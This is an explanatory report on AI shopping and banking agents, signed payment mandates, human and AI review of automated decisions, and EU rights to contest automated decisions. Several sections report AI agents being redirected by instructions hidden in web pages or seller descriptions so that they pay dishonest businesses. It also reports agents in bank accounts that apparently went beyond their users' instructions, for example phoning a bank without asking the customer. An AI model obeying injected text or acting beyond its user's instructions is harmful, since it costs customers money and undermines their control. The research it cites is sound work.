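The study is a stress test, so its failure rates don't apply directly to ordinary shops. The marketplace promoted only products other than the best one, whereas a real shop sometimes promotes a good offer. The headline score also counts choosing the second-best laptop as the same failure as choosing the worst, so it doesn't measure how much money a customer would lose. But the agents failed even though every price and fact in the test was true and available before purchase.

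Sellers may soon have agents of their own. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation, had customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay for one. They scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 if it doesn't. V was twice the average price. For a dinner that costs €20 on average, the right order at that price leaves her €20 better off, and one that lacks the outdoor table she asked for leaves her €20 worse off.

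When the software gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. When the agents had to search for themselves, raising the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the factor was 4.5 in the least biased case, where GPT-4.1 chose contractors and accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the results from *CAVEAT* suggest that agents in 2026 still tend to stop too early.

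A seller's wording can also lead an assistant to recommend a more expensive product. In more than 113,000 trials for *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed a model two equivalent products and added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Only a few left in stock". They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest of these, a seller could charge about €121 for headphones that cost €100 elsewhere and still get half the recommendations.

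Some of that premium may be reasonable, since a product that 10,000 people have chosen may well be better. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" carried one of the largest premiums over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two statements mean the same thing. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o. Research summarised in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) found that models also differ a good deal in how they respond to prices, reviews and endorsements. Two customers with the same request may therefore end up with different products.

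The company that makes the assistant may also have something to sell. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book using a chatbot or a search page. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the 2,012 participants chose sponsored books substantially more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when a search page displayed them prominently. The chatbot's promotion did not make participants significantly less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so the experiments don't show that it left them with books they valued less.

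### Hidden instructions in a web page

A shop's chatbot is most likely to face prompt injection from its customers, but a shopping assistant can face it from anyone who can put text on a page it reads, including a seller, an advertiser or the author of a review. They might use that text to try to make the assistant choose a certain product or reveal the customer's details. The customer probably never sees the text, because she asked the assistant to read the page for her.

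Such attacks exist outside laboratories. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test for software that detects these attacks, includes 32,187 examples built from injections that its developers observed on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. That figure doesn't measure what share of pages contain an attack or how often an assistant obeys one.

AI models vary widely in how easily a dishonest business can manipulate them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, some businesses added false credentials, fabricated reviews or injected instructions to their descriptions. These barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the injected instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation but was vulnerable to the more aggressive injections in the restaurant market. A customer can't easily tell how vulnerable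 her assistant is, but she can limit the damage by not giving it access to her email or savings.

### Terms the customer never saw

An assistant booking a flight will accept the airline's terms because it can't complete the booking otherwise. A "refundable" fare may be refunded only as a voucher or after a fee, and the assistant may never have opened the page with that condition. Most people also skip the terms when they book for themselves, but they at least know there are terms, which the assistant's user may not.

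Preselected extras, such as insurance, cause a similar problem. In *CAVEAT*, preselected add-ons and bundles on their own lowered the share of best purchases by at most ten percentage points, much less than paid placement did. The test did not cover legal conditions, which are harder to score because they matter only if something goes wrong months later.

### Unvetted agents in bank accounts

In October 2026, many outlets reported that large US banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts. These reports, including Hale's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026), go back to an Axios article of 22 October. Its reporter, Madison Mills, explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many of the customers had given an assistant their username and password, against the bank's terms. The agents were largely following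 their users' instructions, but a few appear to have gone further, for example by phoning a bank to complain without consulting the customer.

The evidence that agents have exceeded their instructions is thin. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* says that Reuters confirmed only that banks were blocking agents, and that only Axios reported agents exceeding their instructions. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. "Unvetted" therefore describes most of these agents better than "rogue".

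An AI agent creates a problem for a bank even when it does what its user asks. If it logs in with the customer's password, it has all her permissions, has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record of what it did. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that banks built their fraud controls assuming a human is behind every session. An assistant can therefore receive the same high fraud score as a thief with a stolen password. If the bank relaxes its model to let assistants in, a thief can disguise his own software as one. Digital Transactions expects fraud models both to flag legitimate assistants and to miss fraudulent ones.

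JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab responded by blocking AI agents that log in as the customer. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let approved services read balances but not move money, and Schwab is developing a similar connection. Schwab's chief executive spoke of ten to twenty blocked attempts a week, so the numbers seem small so far.

Banning AI agents from moving money protects the banks' profits as well as their customers. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. An assistant could move a customer's money to an account that pays 3% or more. Matching a 3% rate would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year.

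### What a signed permission proves

The payment industry wants customers to sign a limited permission instead of handing over a password. The customer's phone holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from the text of the permission. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if any character of the text has changed.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses two linked permissions called mandates. The checkout mandate records what the customer is buying, and the payment mandate covers how she pays. If she is present, she signs both once the order is final. According to a guide to the protocol published by the company Eco, the assistant then sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details, receives a credential for the payment, and passes this to the shop with the checkout mandate. The shop checks that the checkout mandate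 matches the order it created, and both sides keep receipts as evidence for any dispute.

A new version of Google's protocol in April 2026 added purchases without the customer present. The customer signs limits in advance, such as which shops and items are allowed, and the assistant buys when it finds a match. Google's example is an assistant that buys scarce tickets the moment they go on sale. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

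Mastercard worked with Google on a related scheme, Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the customer's verified identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is narrower, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned research page. It lets a website verify an agent's identity. That would help a bank tell a known assistant from a thief's software, but the protocol doesn't record what the customer asked for.

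A valid signature proves that someone with access to the customer's key approved a particular text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that she read it or that the assistant chose well. For the flight, she might sign a permission for a refundable ticket to Lisbon under €900. The payment system can reject a ticket for €950, but the permission can't show whether a ticket was the cheapest, because that depends on offers outside the record. If the assistant pays €890 when another airline charges €520, she loses €370 even though every signature is valid.

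Sellers and criminals can exploit this gap. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, shows that someone who manipulates the assistant before the signature can obtain a fully valid set of mandates for a purchase the customer didn't intend. The analysis identified 48 threats and rated eight high in at least one possible setup. It used a test system because no public version of the protocol was yet available to attack.

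### Who pays when an assistant exceeds its instructions?

A signed spending limit should make some disputes easier to resolve. If the customer allowed €900 and the assistant paid €950, the record shows that somebody accepted an order they should have refused. Without such a record, the bank sees only that the password or card number was correct, and the customer has to prove what she told the assistant.

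Some US banks are trying to settle through their contracts who is liable for an AI agent's transactions. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access to her account authorises everything it does. Wells Fargo allows agents, but its terms from 24 November 2026 treat every transaction they start as authorised by the customer. As written, these terms would make customers pay even if a malicious web page had taken over their assistant.

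It is uncertain whether such terms are enforceable. US law on electronic transfers protects consumers against unauthorised payments and doesn't let banks remove that protection by contract. However, the protection generally doesn't cover payments made by a person the customer gave her access details to, until she tells the bank to stop that person's payments. It is unclear whether software counts as a person here, or whether the exclusion covers an assistant that doesn't follow its instructions. The Paypers reports that US officials also think the law may need clarifying. Bank of America is keeping its restrictions until it has worked out who is liable.

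The customer could instead claim against the company that runs the assistant. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* describes the division of liability as a work in progress. She probably has the weakest case when the assistant stays within her limits but chooses badly, since the airline delivered the ticket it sold and the bank made a payment she allowed.

Until the law is clearer, limiting the possible loss may be more useful than arguing about it afterwards. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes accounts at the broker Robinhood that keep an agent's money separate, limit what the agent can do and include a switch to stop it. The customer still bears the risk, but if she puts only €900 in such an account, the assistant can't touch the rest of her savings.

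### Does it help to ask the customer first?

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a human should stay involved when money leaves an account. For a customer, this usually means a confirmation prompt. A customer who wants to fly on 3 May would probably notice the wrong date in a prompt that reads "Lisbon, 4 May, €640, refundable". But the prompt wouldn't tell her that another site had a ticket for €520 or that any refund would be a voucher. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information someone needs to judge an action may not be part of the action.

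Experiments suggest that supervision helps but has limits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and eight while watching a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent, which they could pause to object. Supervising an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also took mental effort and narrowed their attention, according to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The same summary cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that even people who read a long account of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

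People also stop reading prompts that come too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on users' files. User approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the action would do. Since these are all reports of problems, they can't show how often approval works. Someone booking one flight has far more reason to read a single prompt than a programmer has to read the two-hundredth, but she would soon start approving without looking if the assistant asked before every click.

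The prompt asking for her approval should take the price, date and refund conditions directly from the airline's order, because an assistant misled by a hidden instruction may repeat the mistake in its own summary. A signature on that order prevents anyone from changing it after she approves.

Software can do some of the checking before the customer has to. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a fixed list of the user's requirements and a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched widely enough. In the 88-page shop, this raised the share of best purchases from 0% to 80%. With only written advice to do the same things, the share was 13.3%. The agent took about 2.6 times as long with the list and tool, but the delay hardly matters when booking a flight for May. The assistant could then show the customer the next-cheapest ticket alongside its choice, so she could check the comparison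 as well as the date.

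## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The evidence that people who review automated decisions for work reliably catch the machine's mistakes is weak, although most of it comes from courts, police forces and recruitment, and little from fraud teams. A fraud analyst reviews strangers' payments all day, and most of her alerts are false. Her task differs from that of a customer who checks a flight before her AI assistant pays for it, because the customer is reviewing one purchase, made with her own money, for a date she remembers.

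### What does a reviewer need?

A reviewer can add something only if she has information that the model doesn't have. Suppose a fraud model flags the payment for the coat because the customer is using a new phone in a foreign city. An analyst who sees only the phone, the city and the fraud score has little basis for disagreeing with the model. If she calls and learns that the customer broke her old phone on holiday, she can release the payment. In the Child Benefit case, PAYE records provided the missing information, clearing 5,327 parents who were under suspicion because of the travel data.

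Getting such information takes time. An employee who confirms 300 blocks in a seven-hour shift has 84 seconds for each, which is barely enough to read the file, let alone phone anyone.

The analyst also needs the power to act on what she finds. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Among them are that operators have the authority to decide and that they have a suitable way to override the system. If an analyst can confirm a block with one click but has to write a report and find a manager to lift it, she will probably confirm doubtful blocks.

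Finally, her mistakes have to fall on different cases from the model's. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1,000 honest payments and the analyst wrongly confirms 3% of those she reviews. If her mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, 30 payments stay blocked. But some honest payments look suspicious to everyone, such as a large transfer at midnight to an account opened yesterday. If s is the share of false alarms that mislead the analyst just as they misled the model, and e is her error rate on the rest, the number still blocked is

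1,000 × (s + (1 − s)e)

If an analyst reviews 1,000 of the model's false alarms and wrongly upholds 3% of the ordinary ones, plus all those that mislead people as well as the model, 127 mistakes remain when a tenth of the alarms mislead both, and 515 when half do. An analyst with an excellent record on ordinary cases may therefore correct less than half of the model's mistakes.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

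Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews the research and describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, for example by refusing a payment with a score of 0.93 after the customer has sent a valid invoice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by setting aside a customer's worried email because the model scored the transfer as safe. Experts make both errors, and training reduces but does not eliminate them.

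Police officers in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Attention also fades quickly when a machine seems to be working well. The Parliament Magazine describes an accident in the United States in which a car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and its operator had become complacent and stopped supervising it.

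People also overrule outputs that are correct. According to Green, judges in several parts of the US frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Overruling correct outputs doesn't make up for accepting wrong ones, because the same person can make both mistakes.

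Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrules it in ten. If she picks the ten at random, she will typically correct one mistake and spoil nine correct answers, leaving 82 right. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overruling helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

Most fraud alerts are false. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 1,090 were, so an analyst who released every payment would be right 92% of the time and stop no fraud. How often a reviewer disagrees with the machine is therefore a poor measure of how well she does her job. According to Green, European and UK guidance nevertheless warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This test would identify a reviewer who confirms every decision, but not one who overrules the machine at random.

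### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person in charge, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches works.

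An agency can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the machine produces. Exercising discretion requires more of the employee than approval does, but research on judges and others suggests that people typically use their discretion to overrule algorithms in harmful ways.

Green finds three requirements in the policies that call for "meaningful" oversight. Reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. He objects that judges can already overrule their risk scores, with poor results. Explanations don't reliably help either. In several experiments they made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and in one, the explanations weren't even based on how the algorithm worked. (The EDPS also lists the belief that explanations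 improve oversight as a mistaken assumption.) On the third requirement, experiments with judges, law students and members of the public found that a risk score made people give risk more weight than other considerations. They didn't notice the change, so telling them to keep an open mind probably wouldn't prevent it.

These findings stem from a mismatch between the reviewer and the task. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong. Green thinks this is harder than making the prediction, because the reviewer has to assess both the case and a calculation they may not be able to follow.

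He also argues that such policies do harm by making a flawed system look safe. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use alone, a policy that requires human review lets an agency use it anyway. When something goes wrong, the employee nearest to the decision gets the blame. In Detroit, the police department and the companies behind a facial recognition system chose to give officers its matches, and officers arrested a man because of one that was obviously wrong. The companies blamed the officers, and the police chief, who also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, called it sloppy investigative work.

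HMRC emphasised that its staff, not software, decided to suspend Child Benefit payments, but without the PAYE check those staff had little chance of correcting a mistake.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency publish its reasons, along with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval. If the evidence isn't good enough, adding a reviewer would not make the algorithm acceptable. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them.

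### Can better review answer Green?

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge who sees a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will be arrested in the next two years, so she can only compare her own guess with the algorithm's. A fraud analyst or a shop employee handling a refund usually needs to find out what has already happened, and can call the customer, read an invoice or check when the order arrived. With the right information, people may be much better at establishing facts like these than at predicting crime.

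This reply is persuasive, but the Detroit arrest shows its limits. The officers there also had a question of fact to check, whether the man in custody was the man in the picture, and they still followed the machine. Reviewers with access to the facts help only if they have the time and a reason to look at them.

Green himself cites a study of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He considers it an open question how far review can improve. Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has helped in experiments. A bank could ask an analyst to record her view of a payment before showing her the score, although this would take longer and she would still know the system had flagged the payment.

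The Parliament Magazine's article, published when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, argues that human oversight can work and that the law should require testing it. Green wants much the same evidence before an agency may use an algorithm, so the disagreement is mostly about what to assume when nobody has tested the reviewers. Green's assumption seems safer, because customers can't measure how well the reviewers protect them, but a bank or agency that wants to rely on those reviewers can.

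### Would a reviewer notice a biased recommendation?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals can stop a biased AI from discriminating. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or an AI designed to be fair. The researchers also held interviews and workshops to find out how people had reached their decisions.

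Participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Because they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice, their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. Replacing it with the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants also tended to accept suggestions that matched their own preferences, especially for candidates similar to themselves.

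EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is strong evidence against asking reviewers to find bias one case at a time, but weaker evidence about other mistakes, because discrimination is unusually hard to see in a single file. A lender's refusal of one woman with an irregular income may look reasonable until someone compares it with decisions about similar men. A travel record for a flight that a parent never took is wrong regardless of other cases, and the parent can explain why. To find unequal treatment, an organisation has to count outcomes by group, which HMRC failed to do for Northern Ireland.

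### How much work is 1,090 alerts?

A bank that wants an analyst to review all 1,090 alerts from the earlier example needs 109 hours of work if each takes six minutes. Six minutes is the median review time in PixSim, the simulator of Brazil's instant payments by Zeimarani and colleagues. A few cases take much longer than the rest, so the average is higher. For the distribution they use, it is

6 × e^(0.6²/2) ≈ 7.2 minutes

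which brings the total to about 130 hours. If all the alerts arrive in one day, the bank needs 19 analysts working seven hours each. With only ten, it could give each alert less than four minutes.

The simulator also includes mistakes by analysts. They wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review, so about 30 of the 1,000 honest customers would stay blocked. How many frauds they stop depends on the kind of fraud. When a criminal has persuaded the victim to send the money, analysts stop 55% of the payments. If all 90 frauds were of this kind, about 40 would go through after being flagged and reviewed. When a thief has taken over the account, analysts stop 85%, because the device often reveals the fraud. If all 90 were of this kind, about 14 would go through. With the simulator's mix of frauds, about 35 would go through.

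Zeimarani and colleagues assumed the review times and accuracy rates without calibrating them against data, and report that there was no public source for how long a review takes. The 3% also leaves out shared mistakes, because a simulated analyst is no more likely to be misled by a payment that looks very suspicious than by one that barely crossed the threshold. The example therefore shows what would follow from the assumed rates but doesn't measure how accurate real analysts are.

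Even so, it helps to show when review is worth the money. If an hour of an analyst's time costs €30, reviewing all the alerts costs about €3,900. If each missed fraud costs €200, blocking every alert would prevent €18,000 of fraud, while the analysts would prevent only €9,900, assuming all 90 are scams. But the analysts would wrongly block 30 customers instead of 1,000. On these numbers, review is better than automatic blocking once a wrong block costs more than about €12.

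The scams that analysts let through matter more when the frauds are larger. For a transfer of €2,155, the average fraudulent transfer in the European figures, review would be worthwhile only if a wrong block cost at least about €94. If analysts stopped 85% of scams instead of 55%, that threshold would fall to about €34. Better questions for customers who may be under a scammer's influence could therefore be worth more to a bank than faster reviews. None of these figures accounts for the effect on customers of waiting for an answer.

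### When the analysts fall behind

Analysts can't correct mistakes they don't have time to review, and under the Pix rules a payment that nobody reviews in time goes through. Zeimarani and colleagues varied the number of analysts as well as the timing of their shifts. There were enough alerts to keep five analysts busy on average, and the normal team had six.

The simulations compared two ways of handling alerts. A fixed rule automatically blocked the highest-scoring payments and sent those above a lower threshold to analysts, however many were already waiting. A queue-aware rule never blocked payments automatically and raised the threshold for review as the queue grew. The table shows results from ten simulated runs for each team size. Without any checks, victims lost 78% of the money.

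| Analysts | Fixed rule: alerts nobody reviewed in time | Fixed rule: victims' money lost | Queue-aware rule: alerts nobody reviewed in time | Queue-aware rule: victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

Five analysts had just enough hours for the average workload, but they missed almost a fifth of the alerts under the fixed rule because alerts arrive in bursts. Three analysts missed more than three-quarters. With six analysts, the fixed rule was much better than the queue-aware rule, but with three it was no better. With four it appeared worse, but ten further runs did not confirm this. The simulated losses are probably too low, because the fraud model was unrealistically good and the simulation assumed that every bank in Brazil used the same rule.

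More fraud has a similar effect to fewer analysts. When Zeimarani and colleagues raised the amount of fraud fivefold and kept the team at six analysts, every rule they tested stopped only 9% to 16% of the victims' money from leaving the account. A bank with enough reviewers for an ordinary month can therefore have far too few during a wave of scams.

Analysts also make mistakes of their own. With the normal team and the fixed rule, the simulated banks refused an average of 404 legitimate transfers in 20 days. Analysts refused 361 of these, and automatic blocking refused 43. With three analysts, the total fell to 127 because fewer alerts reached a person. Victims lost far more money with the smaller team, but a manager who looked only at wrongly refused payments would conclude that it was doing better.

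Real analysts may cope less well with a heavy workload than simulated ones, whose accuracy doesn't change over a shift. A tired analyst with 60 alerts waiting has a good reason to accept the machine's answer, and automation bias makes it easier to do so.

### A second AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. Starling Bank's agent takes up to 17 seconds to review a money-laundering alert, so it could get through 1,090 alerts in about five hours, even one at a time. It is less certain that the agent would find another system's mistakes.

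In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as reviewers of another AI's recommendations. They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The model reviewing the recommendation saw it alongside four restaurants and seven extracts from customer reviews. The recommendation was correct in half of the tests and broke exactly one of the user's conditions in the other half. When it broke a condition, one extract always revealed the problem, in this example a complaint about an $80 meal for two.

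The researchers then varied how much the first AI appeared to have checked its work. Some recommendations came alone, and others came with a trace, a written account of the steps the AI had supposedly taken. The short trace had four steps and the detailed one seven, including a check of each condition. A fourth version also described a second check that found the violated condition satisfied. The traces were templates written by the researchers, so they contained no new evidence.

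The models reviewing the recommendations became more cautious, rather than less, when given a confident account of careful checking. When the extracts weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, adding a detailed trace cut the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewers missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, can separate a reviewer's ability from its strictness. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects and F the share of correct ones it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

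sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that the reviewer distinguishes good work from bad more clearly, and a lower c means that it rejects work more readily. With the detailed trace, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, so the models became much stricter with little change in their ability to tell good work from bad. The small rise in d′ is uncertain because the reviewers caught almost every mistake in the test, which left little room to measure an improvement.

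The models also differed widely. When the extracts had no labels, the longest trace raised Qwen3-Next's wrong rejections from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude Opus models started below 27% and rose by about ten points. Labelling each extract with its restaurant reduced Qwen3-Next's 96% to 65%, since much of the difficulty was working out which restaurant a complaint was about. But even with labels, the three weaker models rejected more correct work as the traces grew longer. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence could not have been used to find its mistakes, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

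Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed mistake does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, assuming that half of the recommendations are wrong. The trace is much harder to justify in fraud review, where most alerts concern honest customers. If the same rates applied to the 1,090 alerts, the trace would lead the AI to stop about one more fraud and refuse 210 more legitimate payments. It would be worthwhile only if a missed fraud did about 167 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, compared with 20 times for the coat.

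Restaurant recommendations differ greatly from fraud alerts, so these rates shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The test also always displayed the evidence of each mistake, which made it easier, whereas a real reviewer might have to discover that an invoice is forged. Chen and colleagues tested no human reviewers on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse.

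A second AI can also share the first one's blind spots, especially if it sees only the data behind the original score, like the fraud agent that Sharma tested. If both use the same language model, a hidden instruction in an invoice that fools one may well fool the other. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the first AI's account before the second sees it, which stops it from influencing the verdict.

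### What does it mean that 84% check?

*AI Adoption Research*, a UK study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sounds more reassuring than this evidence because 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025, and asked the 700 that used AI how much human oversight they applied to its outputs or decisions. Of those, 67% said significant input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. The rest didn't know or said that it varied.

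About 85% of these businesses used AI to process or generate text, and only 7% used AI agents. One firm described its oversight as having an employee proofread blog posts from ChatGPT. That work has little in common with deciding whether a stranger's payment is a scam, because the proofreader needs to see only the text and can correct a bad sentence before anyone else reads it.

Human review also looked less formal in the follow-up interviews than in the percentages. Most businesses said somebody always reviewed the outputs, but they usually left this to the person who had used the AI, and only a few had a set procedure. One large business that used ChatGPT to save time said no oversight was required. The ICO observes that oversight practices vary widely.

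The answers came from whoever was responsible for technology in each business. That person probably knows whether the firm expects its staff to check, but may not know whether they do so when they are busy. DSIT did not target public administration, health or education, so the survey provides little evidence about agencies such as HMRC.

The survey shows that most businesses using AI see checking as part of using it, and that few admit to doing none. The businesses weren't asked how many mistakes their checks find. A bank whose analysts let 40 of 90 scams through could truthfully report significant checking, as could a firm whose AI reviewer rejects 60% of correct work.

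A bank could test what its reviewers catch by mixing old cases with known outcomes into their normal queue, without telling them which ones. If it included 200 confirmed scams and the analysts released 90, it would know that review stops roughly 55% of such payments. The test would also need honest payments, because an analyst could stop every scam by refusing everything.

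## When does the law give a person the right to have an automated decision reviewed?

A customer can insist on a review only if the law gives her that right, however well the bank's analysts review alerts. Suppose our customer sets up a new phone on a Friday evening, changes her banking password and pays three wedding suppliers for the first time. The bank's model gives her account a high fraud score, and its software freezes the account without any employee looking at it. Her rent is due on Monday. She wants to know why the bank suspected her, and she wants to show the suppliers' invoices to somebody who can lift the freeze.

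In the EU and the UK, data protection law generally entitles her to both, though perhaps not before Monday. The US has no general federal law that does so. It also matters that she holds the account in her own name, because European data protection law protects people, not companies, and the main US law on electronic transfers covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. Kyle Horn, the precious-metals dealer with $50,000 frozen, would gain little from either law if his company held the account.

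### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An account freeze that cuts someone off from their rent money almost certainly qualifies, but a declined payment for a coat probably doesn't, because the buyer can try another card.

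A firm may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The bank would probably rely on its contract with her, arguing that it can't keep her money safe without software that reacts within seconds. It might also cite laws that require it to monitor payments. The closest the GDPR comes to a fraud exemption is in its preamble, which mentions fraud and tax evasion as areas where a law may authorise automated decisions. But the bank would need an actual law that authorises the freeze, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that the safeguards in such a law must also include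 human intervention.

Banks have a strong case for freezing accounts automatically, since a thief can empty an account in minutes and an analyst may not be free for hours. This doesn't justify refusing a review afterwards, because the money is safe once the account is frozen and a review takes only an analyst's time. National laws can still restrict these rights where necessary and proportionate to prevent crime, so customers may have weaker rights in one member state than in another.

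The bank has a month to act on her request, or up to three months if it is complex. EU payment law requires a faster response when a bank blocks a card or another payment instrument because it suspects fraud. The bank must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, but it can withhold its reasons for the block if giving them would compromise security or break another law. It must also lift the block once those reasons no longer exist.

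### When a score counts as a decision

Some banks buy fraud scores from other companies. In 2023, the Court of Justice had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to a person called OQ in the case, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept secret how much weight it gave each fact. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

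The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have to explain it to OQ. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which firms must obey even if nobody invokes it.

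If another company supplied the score behind the frozen account, our customer may therefore have rights against that company as well as the bank. The ruling also makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each freeze, since an employee who almost always follows the score is drawing strongly on it. This second point is a reasonable reading of the case but not settled law, because the Court didn't specify how closely a firm must follow a score and was considering two separate companies, not two steps within one bank.

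### What does the bank have to explain?

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what led to it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had judged the customer's finances too weak in an automated assessment.

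The Court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

For the frozen account, the bank might write: "We froze your account because you paid three new recipients within an hour of changing your phone and password. We would have allowed the payments from your old phone." The customer would then know to send the invoices and proof that the phone is hers.

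A thief could also learn from the same letter, but that is a much better reason to keep exact thresholds and weights secret than to hide the events, since the thief already knows that he changed the password.

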